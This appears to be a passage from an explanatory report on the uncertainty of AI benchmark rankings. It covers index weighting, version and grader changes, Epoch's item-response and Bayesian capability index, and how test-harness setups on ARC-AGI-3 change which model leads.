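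All these margins are for a fixed set of nine tests, but a claim that one model is better in general also depends on which tests Artificial Analysis chose. Similarly, in Neuhof and Benjamini's analysis of MMLU, the choice of subjects mattered more than the choice of wording. In October, Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by four points on both FrontierCode and HLE-Diamond. GPT-6 Astra won by four on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 11 on CritPt, although its CritPt result came from a lower effort setting than its Index score.

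The standard deviation of these four gaps is about 7 points. If the nine tests were a random sample of possible tests, and the gap between two models varied this much from test to test, the gap in their Index scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points and a margin of error of about 5 points. Four tests are too few for a reliable estimate, but the calculation suggests that only the largest leads on the Index support a claim about general ability.

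A different selection of tasks produced a different leader in November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to have the most impact and left out industries such as government and real estate.

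### How a weight can choose the leader

The gap between two models on a composite index is

gap = sum of weight × (A's score − B's score) over all the tests

If A is ahead on every test, it leads under any set of weights, but if each model wins at least one test, the leader depends on the weights. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5, six different models led at least one of the nine tests, so any of the six could have ranked first under some set of weights.

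Carbon's first place in October depended on one of the smallest weights. Its hallucination rate was 11%, against 50% for Opus 5.5. At a weight of 5%, that difference gave Carbon an advantage of almost two points, although its total lead was only one. Changing the weight and scaling the others to fit gives these results:

| Weight for not guessing | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
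| 0% | 57.4 | 58.4 | Opus 5.5 by 1 |
| 5% (actual) | 59 | 58 | Carbon by 1 |
| 10% | 60.6 | 57.6 | Carbon by 3 |

None of these weights is wrong. Someone who relies on a model for facts that are hard to check might want a weight of 10% or more, while a programmer whose tests catch most mistakes might want zero. More tasks would make the scores in each column more precise, but wouldn't determine which row to use.

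The published weights don't fully show how much each test affects the ranking. A test on which all the models get similar scores has little effect on the order, whatever its weight. The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 of the original 70 problems because seven frontier models solved them in every attempt. Removing those problems makes the gaps between the seven models' scores 1.75 times as large. A 10% weight on the subset therefore contributes as much to the gaps between their index scores as a 17.5% weight on the full test would.

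### A new version, a new order

In January 2026 the Index moved from version 3.0 to version 4.0, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped places although neither model had changed. On the old version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to Aigazine, a small news site. On the new version, Opus 4.5 scored 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, which also gives 73 as the highest score on the old version. The 70 for Opus 4.5 has weaker support, so the size of the earlier lead is less certain.

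Artificial Analysis's version history confirms the changes to the tests but doesn't list the models' scores. Version 4.0 replaced MMLU-Pro (knowledge), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) with GDPval-AA (professional work), AA-Omniscience and CritPt. VentureBeat noted that AI companies had long cited the three dropped tests in their marketing. Version 4.0 also introduced the four equally weighted categories, which changed the weights of the remaining tests.

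AA-Omniscience probably hurt Gemini 3 Pro, because version 4.0 was the first to penalize guessing. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* says that Gemini 3 Pro had struggled with hallucinations and that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower. At today's weight of 5%, an improvement of that size would add 1.9 points to the index, more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5. Determining how much each change contributed to the switch would require both models' scores on every test in both versions.

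The reversal also left the two models nearly tied. Gemini 3 Pro's three-point lead became a one-point lead for Opus 4.5, and The Decoder described the top three models on version 4.0 as being in a three-way tie. Reported scores also varied within that version. The Decoder listed GPT-5.2 at 50 points, while *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* listed it at 51, possibly because Artificial Analysis updated the GDPval-AA ratings in the Index while version 4.0 was in use.

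### When scores from different versions don't match

Artificial Analysis has changed the Index often since then. Between June and November 2026 it released eight versions, counting small patches. None of the tests in version 3.0 remains in its original form, though HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are successors to two of them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in September, it said it had held back updates to keep the Index stable during major model launches. Stability makes launches easier to compare but keeps outdated tests in the average longer.

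A new version of the index can change the size of the gap between models as well as their order. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. Claude Opus 5 had 63 points in August on version 4.1.1, while the newer Opus 5.5 first scored 58 on version 5. The lower score isn't evidence that Anthropic's models got worse, because version 5 has harder tests.

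Even a change of grader can shift a model's score. For the August patch, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI models that graded three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points without any change to the model. In November, version 5.0.1 improved the grading of CritPt, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model. This is probably why Carbon and Opus 5.5 each scored one point higher in mid-November than in late October. A reader who compared Neon's 61 with Carbon's original 59, rather than its later 60, would have seen a lead of two points instead of one.

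This mistake is even easier to make with the firm's separate Coding Agent Index. Carbon scored 59 on it in the October post and 55 in the November one, while Opus 5.5 fell from 62 to 58. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the drop in either post, but the equal fall for both models suggests that the test changed. Neon scored 59 in November, about three points ahead of Carbon on the same version of the test, but comparing that 59 with Carbon's October score would suggest a tie.

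## The Epoch Capabilities Index: estimating ability and difficulty together

Artificial Analysis can use fixed weights because it runs every model on the same nine tests. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines whatever results are available from more than 50 benchmarks, including Epoch AI's own tests and scores that AI developers and benchmark makers have reported. Most models have results on fewer than half of these benchmarks. An earlier version of the data had 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, which covers at most a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

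A plain average of benchmark scores would be unfair because leaving out hard benchmarks could raise a model's average. The index therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so results on one can help interpret results on another. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents the approach, which Epoch developed with funding from Google DeepMind and in collaboration with its researchers.

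### Comparing models that share no test

The index uses the two-parameter curve of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single test item and the benchmark's slope in place of the item's discrimination. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Turned around, the formula converts any score into a distance from the benchmark's difficulty:

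capability − difficulty = ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

Suppose model A has a score only on benchmark X, model B only on benchmark Y, and a third model, M, on both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1.

| | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | – |
| Model B | – | 40% |
| Model M | 50% | 20% |

M's capability equals the difficulty of X and is 13.9 points below the difficulty of Y, so Y is 13.9 points harder than X. A's capability is 8.5 points above the difficulty of X. B's capability is 4.1 points below the difficulty of Y, which puts it 9.8 points above that of X. B therefore leads A by 1.3 points, although its score was 30 percentage points lower.

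That lead depends heavily on M. If M had scored 25% on Y, Y would be only 11.0 points harder than X, and A would lead B by 1.5 points, even with A's and B's own scores unchanged. The real index has many linking models, so a single score matters much less, but Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift slightly even when its own data haven't changed.

### Equal difficulty, different slopes

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first three rows below are Epoch's figures, and the last two follow from the formula:

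| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |

Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty. An increase in ECI from 145 to 150 corresponds to a gain of 24 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML. From 160 to 165, the gains are only about 3 points on ARC-AGI and 6 on WeirdML.

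### Why scores near 0% or 100% say little about order

Scores also contain noise. Epoch assumes that the noise is largest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks toward both ends:

standard deviation of a score = 2 × σ × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

Here σ is the benchmark's own noise level. If σ is 0.1, a score typically varies by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, by 6 around 90% and by 2 around 99%.

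The noise shrinks toward the ends, but the curve flattens faster. Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate error in a capability estimate from a single score:

error in capability ≈ 2 × σ ÷ (slope × √(score × (1 − score)))

| Score | Error from ARC-AGI (ECI points) | Error from WeirdML (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 11.5 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 25 |

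These figures again assume a σ of 0.1 for both benchmarks. At an ARC-AGI score of 95%, the error is more than four ECI points, while the leading models are often only a point or two apart. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simpler version of the index with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If that noise were the same size at every score, the error at 95% would be more than five times the error at 50%, instead of 2.3 times.

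Under Epoch's assumptions, a model with an ECI score of 145 would beat a model at 150 on ARC-AGI about 4% of the time. A model at 160 would beat one at 165 about 22% of the time, even though the gap is also 5 points.

In older results, for example, GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 3%. These problems were so hard for both models that one or two lucky answers could decide the order. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 led 92% to 82%. The index put GPT-4 ten points ahead.

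### The Bayesian fit

On 4 November 2026, Epoch switched from a bootstrap to a Bayesian model to estimate the uncertainty. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry and Álvarez, 2026), the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

A Bayesian fit starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the scores. Epoch's priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. They ignore a model's release date, developer and computing power, so they don't assume that a newer model is more capable. The fit estimates the typical slope and noise level from all the benchmarks together, which keeps a benchmark with few results from getting an extreme estimate of either.

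The fit models each score with a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. A bell curve centered on an expected score of 97%, by contrast, would give some probability to scores above 100%. The beta distribution also excludes exactly 0 and 1, so Epoch first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

Each benchmark has its own noise level σ, which covers everything the curve misses, including the effects of having few tasks, differences in test setup, and a model's unusual strength on that kind of task. A benchmark with erratic results gets a high σ and has less influence. The fit doesn't use the number of tasks directly, so a benchmark with 40 problems and one with 3,000 differ in influence only if their estimated slopes or noise levels differ.

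A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, after normalization to adjust for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 32.5% would normally count as 10%. All of a qualifying model's scores count, including those near 0% or 100%. Epoch's general introduction to the index still gives a looser rule, which requires four scores of any value.

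As with Arena's scores, the zero point is arbitrary. So is the size of a point, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch therefore fits the model on a raw scale and then converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model's raw value − Sonnet's) ÷ (GPT-5's raw value − Sonnet's)

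The fit produces at least 4,000 draws, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that is plausible given the data. Epoch rescales each draw separately, so the two anchor models have the same values in every draw and no uncertainty. For every other model, it publishes the average over the draws and a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model and its priors are right, the true value has a 90% chance of being in that interval. For a bell curve, a 90% interval is about 16% narrower than a 95% interval like Arena's.

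### GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5

In August 2026, before the switch, Epoch AI's data had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in first place by 0.29 points. By 1 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was ahead by 0.77. Both sets of 90% intervals came from the older bootstrap method:

| Model | August | 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 (158.43 to 170.30) | 161.71 (158.95 to 164.88) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 (158.16 to 169.22) | 162.48 (159.33 to 165.76) |
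| GPT-5 | 150.00 (147.33 to 156.34) | 150.00 (no interval) |

The August intervals are lopsided. GPT-5.5 Pro's extends 2.9 points below its score and 9.0 above. GPT-5 also has an interval in August, although Epoch had fixed its score at 150. Epoch probably set the scale once, from its best estimates, rather than resetting it for each bootstrap sample. Whenever a sample stretched the scale, the high-scoring models, including GPT-5, moved up together.

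The other August intervals fit this explanation. The upper part is 4.0 points long for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 9.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so it grows with the score, as it would if the scale stretched. In Epoch AI's September data, the anchors no longer have intervals, and the intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 are nearly symmetrical and about half as wide as in August. New data may account for part of the change, but the loss of the upper tails suggests that much of the August uncertainty was about the scale rather than the two models.

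This shared error can hide a clear difference. In August the intervals of GPT-5.5 Pro and the older GPT-5.2 overlapped by almost two points, even though their scores were 7.5 points apart. In September a gap of almost four points separated the intervals.

Some intervals are uneven for reasons specific to the model. In September, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.82, with an interval from 140.52 to 157.77. If a model has few informative results, one or two of them can greatly shift one end of the interval.

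Fixed anchors don't remove all the shared error. Suppose that in one draw the raw values are 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2 for GPT-5, 3.0 for model A and 2.9 for model B. A then gets 160 ECI points and B gets 159. If another draw puts GPT-5 at 1.8 and leaves the rest unchanged, A gets 163.3 and B gets 162.2. The change in GPT-5's raw value raises both scores by more than three points, but the gap between them only grows from 1 point to about 1.1. Each model's separate interval includes this shared movement, so comparing the intervals makes it look less certain which model is ahead than it is.

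### The probability that one model is ahead

A direct comparison looks at both models within the same draw:

P(A is more capable than B) = number of draws in which A's value is higher ÷ number of draws

Six invented draws are enough to show the method:

| Draw | Model A | Model B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 157 | +1 |
| 2 | 159 | 159.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 160 | 158.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 162 | 161 | +1 |
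| 5 | 164 | 162.5 | +1.5 |
| 6 | 166 | 164.5 | +1.5 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, but A scores higher in five of the six draws, so the probability that A is ahead is 83%. Someone who had only the two separate lists and paired every A value with every B value would find A ahead in 21 of 36 pairs, or 58%. The difference comes entirely from the error the models share.

The share of the same draws in which A beats every other model is the probability that A is the best, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of A − B form a 90% credible interval for the gap. The probability that A is ahead of B doesn't depend on the anchors, because converting a draw to the ECI scale never changes the order of the models.

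The result has some simulation error. Epoch requires every estimated value to have an effective sample size of at least 400, meaning the draws carry as much information as at least 400 independent draws. If that also holds for the comparison, a probability near 50% has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

The published intervals allow only a rough estimate of the probability that GPT-5.5 Pro or Fable 5 was actually the more capable of the two. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that GPT-5.5 Pro, which led in August, was more capable is 52% with independent errors and 57% with a correlation of 0.9. For Fable 5, which led in September, the probability is 61% with independent errors and 66% with a correlation of 0.5. Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro on the index, but the evidence for the leading model was weak in both months. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were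 also within 1.5 points of first place in September.

### Newer leaders and a revised history

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported on 16 September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had taken the lead with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. If the errors were about as large as those for the September leaders, Astra's two-point lead would mean a probability of roughly 75% to 85% that it was more capable than Fable 5.1. That is fairly good evidence, but well short of the 95% that people often ask for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index by November. Hong tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

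Epoch has also used the index to calculate how long each model stayed in first place. It counted any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, though it acknowledged that some increases were within the confidence intervals. In the September data, 13 reasoning models had set a record on release. The median increase from one to the next was 2.2 points, and three of the 12 increases were smaller than one point.

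A refit can change this history. In the August data, GPT-5.5 Pro had led since its release on 23 April. In the September data, Fable 5 overtook it on 9 June, which cut GPT-5.5 Pro's time in first place to 47 days.

### Missing and selected scores

The fit uses only the available scores and treats missing ones as uninformative. That is reasonable if nobody has run the test, but not if a developer ran it and kept a poor result private. Suppose a developer publishes only the half of a model's results that turned out better than expected. With a σ of 0.1, the published scores in the middle of the curve would be about 8 percentage points too high on average. On benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, that would add about 3 ECI points, which is more than most leads among the top models, and the credible interval would not account for this bias.

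Epoch acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. It reduces the problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. The risk is probably greatest just after a launch, when the developer's own figures make up more of the evidence.

The settings used to test a model can also affect its ECI. Researchers who rebuilt the index confirm that Epoch takes a model's best score on each benchmark. Epoch's August data list the same ECI, 161.00, for Fable 5 at several effort settings, and a single value for Claude Opus 4.6 across at least five settings, from no visible reasoning to maximum effort.

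The index may therefore combine results from different settings, so its value can reflect a performance that the model doesn't achieve in any single setting. Taking the best of several results also favors models that people have tested more often. If five settings were equally good, the best result would be about 1.2 standard deviations too high on average, as with the private variants at Arena. Real settings can differ a lot, however. An earlier version of the index rated them separately and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a value of 142.5 with extended reasoning and 138.1 without.

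### One ability or several

A single scale assumes that models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others, which is broadly true. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares the index to IQ, which works because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

But the pattern has exceptions, and they can change which model leads. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, scaled so that a model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In September, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and had a record 170 in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch had already found in May that most generations of Claude models did better in software engineering, and worse in mathematics, than their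 general scores would suggest.

Talents like these also make the credible intervals too narrow. The fit treats a model's deviations on different benchmarks as independent noise. But a model that is unusually good at coding will probably do better than expected on all the coding benchmarks, so those results, like related questions within a benchmark, provide less evidence than independent results would. Lewis adds that the mix of benchmarks can skew the scale. If Epoch added many hard coding benchmarks, models that are strong at coding would score higher.

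A four-axis version of the index, which separate researchers fitted in August 2026, gives each model four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark becomes

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where S is the same S-shaped curve, g is the score from guessing, d is the difficulty, the θ values are the model's abilities, and each a shows how much the benchmark depends on that ability. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them most clearly: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests.

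In this version, a test-taker can lead on one axis and trail on another. The best AI models rank above every group of humans in scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles. Comparing two models then produces four probabilities, and naming an overall winner requires deciding how much each axis counts.

The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a single axis does, but it needs more data than exist. Only 6% of its grid has a score, and without further assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The researchers therefore built in an expectation that each release in a model family improves on the one before. This helped the fits agree on the axes but made the results less useful for testing whether a new model beats its predecessor. Even with this expectation, four of ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

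### Does a point always mean the same amount?

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But Lewis argues that AI capability has no known scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements.

Within the statistical model, Epoch's claim means that the same number of ECI points always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Five points multiply the odds by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML, whatever an AI model's starting score. Lewis objects that this regularity comes from the choice of an S-shaped logistic curve. The curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two, on every benchmark with the same slope. Lewis says other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the AI models differently. Even a perfect scale of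 success on benchmark questions would not show how much more useful one AI model is than another.

Epoch partly concedes this last point, since it notes that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. When it launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Suppose that relationship held exactly, and three models had 140, 150 and 160 points:

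| ECI | Time horizon | Lead over the model below |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1 hour | – |
| 150 | 4 hours | 10 points, or 3 hours |
| 160 | 16 hours | 10 points, or 12 hours |

The two leads are equal in points, but one is four times as large in hours. Any conversion in which a higher value stays higher preserves the order, but not necessarily the distances. The probability that one model is ahead also stays the same, because the order is unchanged within every draw. The probability that a model leads by at least two points can change, because it depends on distance.

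The models' order could also change. Converting finished scores can't alter it, but refitting the index with a different curve would change how much each result counts and could swap two nearly tied models. Lewis expects such changes to affect only the details, not the broad picture.

The dispute matters more for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch found that the best models gained 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared and 14 points a year afterward. Lewis suggests that new benchmarks may explain part of this acceleration, because those from 2024 onward focus on tasks that suit reasoning models and have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. WeirdML, with its shallow slope, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation "far from conclusive".

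A gap can also be expressed in time, which requires only the order of the models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.33 in the September data. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. Rescaling the scores would not change this figure, but it depends on when companies choose to release their models. It is also uncertain because the two models' 90% intervals overlap.

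## ARC-AGI-3: two models change places with the test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. An AI agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a list of allowed actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, the ranking of two leading models depended on the software that connected them to the games.

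The score measures efficiency as well as success. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%, partly, no doubt, because people who gave up on a level don't count toward its baseline. Anyone can play the 25 public games, but the main scores come from a "semi-private" set of 55.

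### The scores in both setups

ARC Prize reports results from two setups, which it calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |

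Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points in the standard setup and trails it by 2.3 in the adapted one. The standard scores of the first three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. In November, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put Fable 5.2's standard score at 79%, which would reduce its lead to 8.7 points.

Fable's 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with no setup listed. This figure is almost certainly an adapted score, because the same column has GPT-6.2 at 100% and Argon at 97.46%, which match their adapted scores.

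The order changed because the adapted setup helped Astra more than it helped Fable. Part of the difference is because Fable started at 81.2% and could gain at most 18.8 points.

### What the adapted setup adds

The two setups differ mainly in what the model can retain. In the standard setup, every model plays through the same minimal interface and selects what to record in visible notes. The adapted setup uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the private reasoning from earlier moves and summarize the conversation when space runs out.

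OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It found that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It also lost the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both of OpenAI's memory settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced roughly a sixth as much output.

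Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, matters far more in one setup than in the other. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels:

| Effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
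| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The effort level changes the standard score by up to 45 points but the adapted score by only about three. More effort doesn't always help. In the standard setup, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. Higher effort usually cost less, perhaps because a model that works out a game finishes it in fewer moves. Even the cheapest standard run cost about $475 per game.

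The number of effort levels tested can therefore affect a comparison. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 only at high effort because it had little time before the model's launch, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). If ARC Prize had also tested GPT-6 Astra only at high effort, Astra's standard score would have been 54.8% instead of 62.7%.

### The case for equal conditions

The standard scores are the relevant ones for a buyer or researcher who wants to know which model performs better with the same limited tools. ARC Prize also believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, without help from software built around it.

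Human engineers can provide that help. The Decoder described a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that people had designed its agent software for, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly reflected how well the engineers understood the first game.

General-purpose software can raise scores almost as far. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Some of the gain came from rerunning, at a higher effort level, any game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

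Noqta reported that François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, rejected software "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as testers disclose the settings and the cost. The adapted setup is of the kind he accepted.

Identical conditions may still suit one model better than another. After OpenAI published its July results, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older connection that lacked features Claude's already had. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings kept the comparison fair. But a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the software discards that reasoning, so some of Fable's lead in the standard setup could reflect how well each model works with this interface.

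The standard setup can also change. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded its default prompt to invite models to carry information forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. ARC Prize also planned a spending limit for each game, which could stop a slow or expensive model before it finishes.

### The case for best achievable performance

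Most customers don't use a model through ARC Prize's minimal interface. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that removes the memory features may predict very little for someone choosing between those products and Anthropic's.

Some comparisons are deliberately between complete products. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's Codex 67 points on its Coding Agent Index, and Claude Fable 5.1 with Anthropic's Claude Code 70. As with the SWE-bench Verified entries, the three-point lead reflects the model and agent software together, which is the combination a programmer choosing a product needs to compare.

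A score from a well-tuned setup is a lower limit on a model's best achievable performance, and a rival may score lower only because its setup was tuned less. The adapted setup reduces this problem by giving each model its own developer's memory features, but better settings may still exist for either model.

On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted scores are also too close to 100% to separate the leaders. If all 55 games count equally, each is worth 1.8 points, so Astra's 2.3-point lead over Fable equals little more than one game. The standard scores leave more room for differences.

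The standard comparison is therefore better evidence for claims about a model's general reasoning, despite the doubts about its interface. The adapted scores, on which the two models nearly tie, are more relevant to claims about what customers can get done.

### Why more games would not settle it

ARC Prize's report on GPT-6 Astra gives neither confidence intervals nor the number of times the model played each game. The average scores are still enough to estimate the largest likely error from the choice of games. For a given average, scores vary most when every game is either a complete success or a complete failure. In that case, Astra's 70.3% on 55 games would have a standard error of 6.2 points, and Fable's 81.2% would have a standard error of 5.3 points.

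If those errors were independent, Fable's 10.9-point lead would have a margin of error of about 16 points. At a correlation of 0.75, as in the earlier 500-question example, the margin would be about 8 points. Fable's lead in the standard setup is therefore probably real but not certain to hold on new games. With Mowshowitz's figure of 79%, the lead would be borderline even at a correlation of 0.75.

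The effect of the setup on Astra is much clearer. Astra scored 100% on every game in the adapted setup, so the difference on each game is 100 minus its standard score. The average difference is 29.7 points, with a margin of error of at most about 12, so chance in the choice of games can't explain it.

With a hundred times as many games and the same averages, the interval around Astra's standard score would shrink to about 69% to 72%, and the adapted score would still be 100%. The extra games would make both scores more precise but wouldn't close the gap, because the model would still lose its reasoning after every move in one setup and keep it in the other. Repeating each game would average out lucky and unlucky attempts, but it wouldn't change the memory rules in either setup.

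The confidence interval around either score uses only results from that score's test setup, so it does not measure how the score would change under a different setup.

### Computing limits on coding tests

Even with the same agent software, changing the limits on computing resources can alter a score. Anthropic measured this in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). It ran the same Claude model under six sets of limits, each time on the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, an older version of the command-line test in the Intelligence Index. The strictest set held each task to exactly its listed resources, and the loosest had no cap.

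The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on resources than with the strictest limits. Failures of the computing environment, such as a program being stopped for briefly using too much memory, fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%. Raising the limits to about three times the listed resources mainly prevented such failures, and the changes in score were within the noise. Above that level, the agent could also succeed with approaches that needed more memory, which made the test itself easier.

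Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is still almost twice the median gain of a new record over the previous one on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Anthropic advised readers to be skeptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers had documented and matched their computing setups.

### Reporting the setup error

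The simplest way to report this kind of error is to give the score in each setup, with its own sampling interval, and then state the range across setups separately. For the two models on ARC-AGI-3, that gives:

| | Standard setup (95% interval) | Adapted setup (95% interval) | Range across setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (57–81) | 100% (93–100) | 70.3–100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% (69–89) | 97.7% (90–100) | 81.2–97.7% |
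| Leader | Fable by 10.9 points | Astra by 2.3 points | Order changes |

The intervals again treat each game as a complete success or failure, so they are probably too wide. They use the Wilson formula, which still works for scores at or near 100%, where the usual formula does not.

The last column shows the range across two setups. It isn't a confidence interval and has no probability attached, because ARC Prize chose the setups deliberately rather than at random. A third setup could give a result well outside the range, as one did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public score rose from 38.3% with OpenAI's settings to 95.4% with the software from Zeng and colleagues. Combining the setup range with the sampling interval would hide which error a larger test could reduce.

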